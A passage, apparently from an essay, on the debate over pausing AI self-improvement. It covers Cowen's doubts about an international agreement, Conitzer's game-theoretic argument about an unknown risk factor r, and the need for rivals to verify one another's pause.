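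Cowen doesn't think such an agreement is possible. In 2023 he pointed out that governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization, and argued that an American pause would leave the world with a "more Chinese" version of the problem. Other sceptics suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products, though Conitzer doubts that a company would advertise how much damage its product could do. In its post on self-improvement, Anthropic was fairly restrained about the results. It predicted that elections, and studies of a drug's effects over decades, would still take as long as they do now, so most people would feel the change only gradually.

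Conitzer's game also leaves out the possibility that either party could learn the size of *r* by waiting, which matters to the case for a pause. Most people at the event thought *r* was much larger than 3/2, but Conitzer says nobody has a clear way to think about it. He concludes that people can't claim self-improvement is safe while they don't understand its risks. That is a good reason to use a pause for research, and the same reasoning applies to a claim that self-improvement is certain to end badly.

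A pause requires less knowledge of the danger than most precautions do, because it works in much the same way whether the harm would have come from a terrorist, a government or the AI itself. But it requires more knowledge of other people, because those who pause have to be able to tell whether their rivals have stopped too. They also have to agree on the conditions for starting again.
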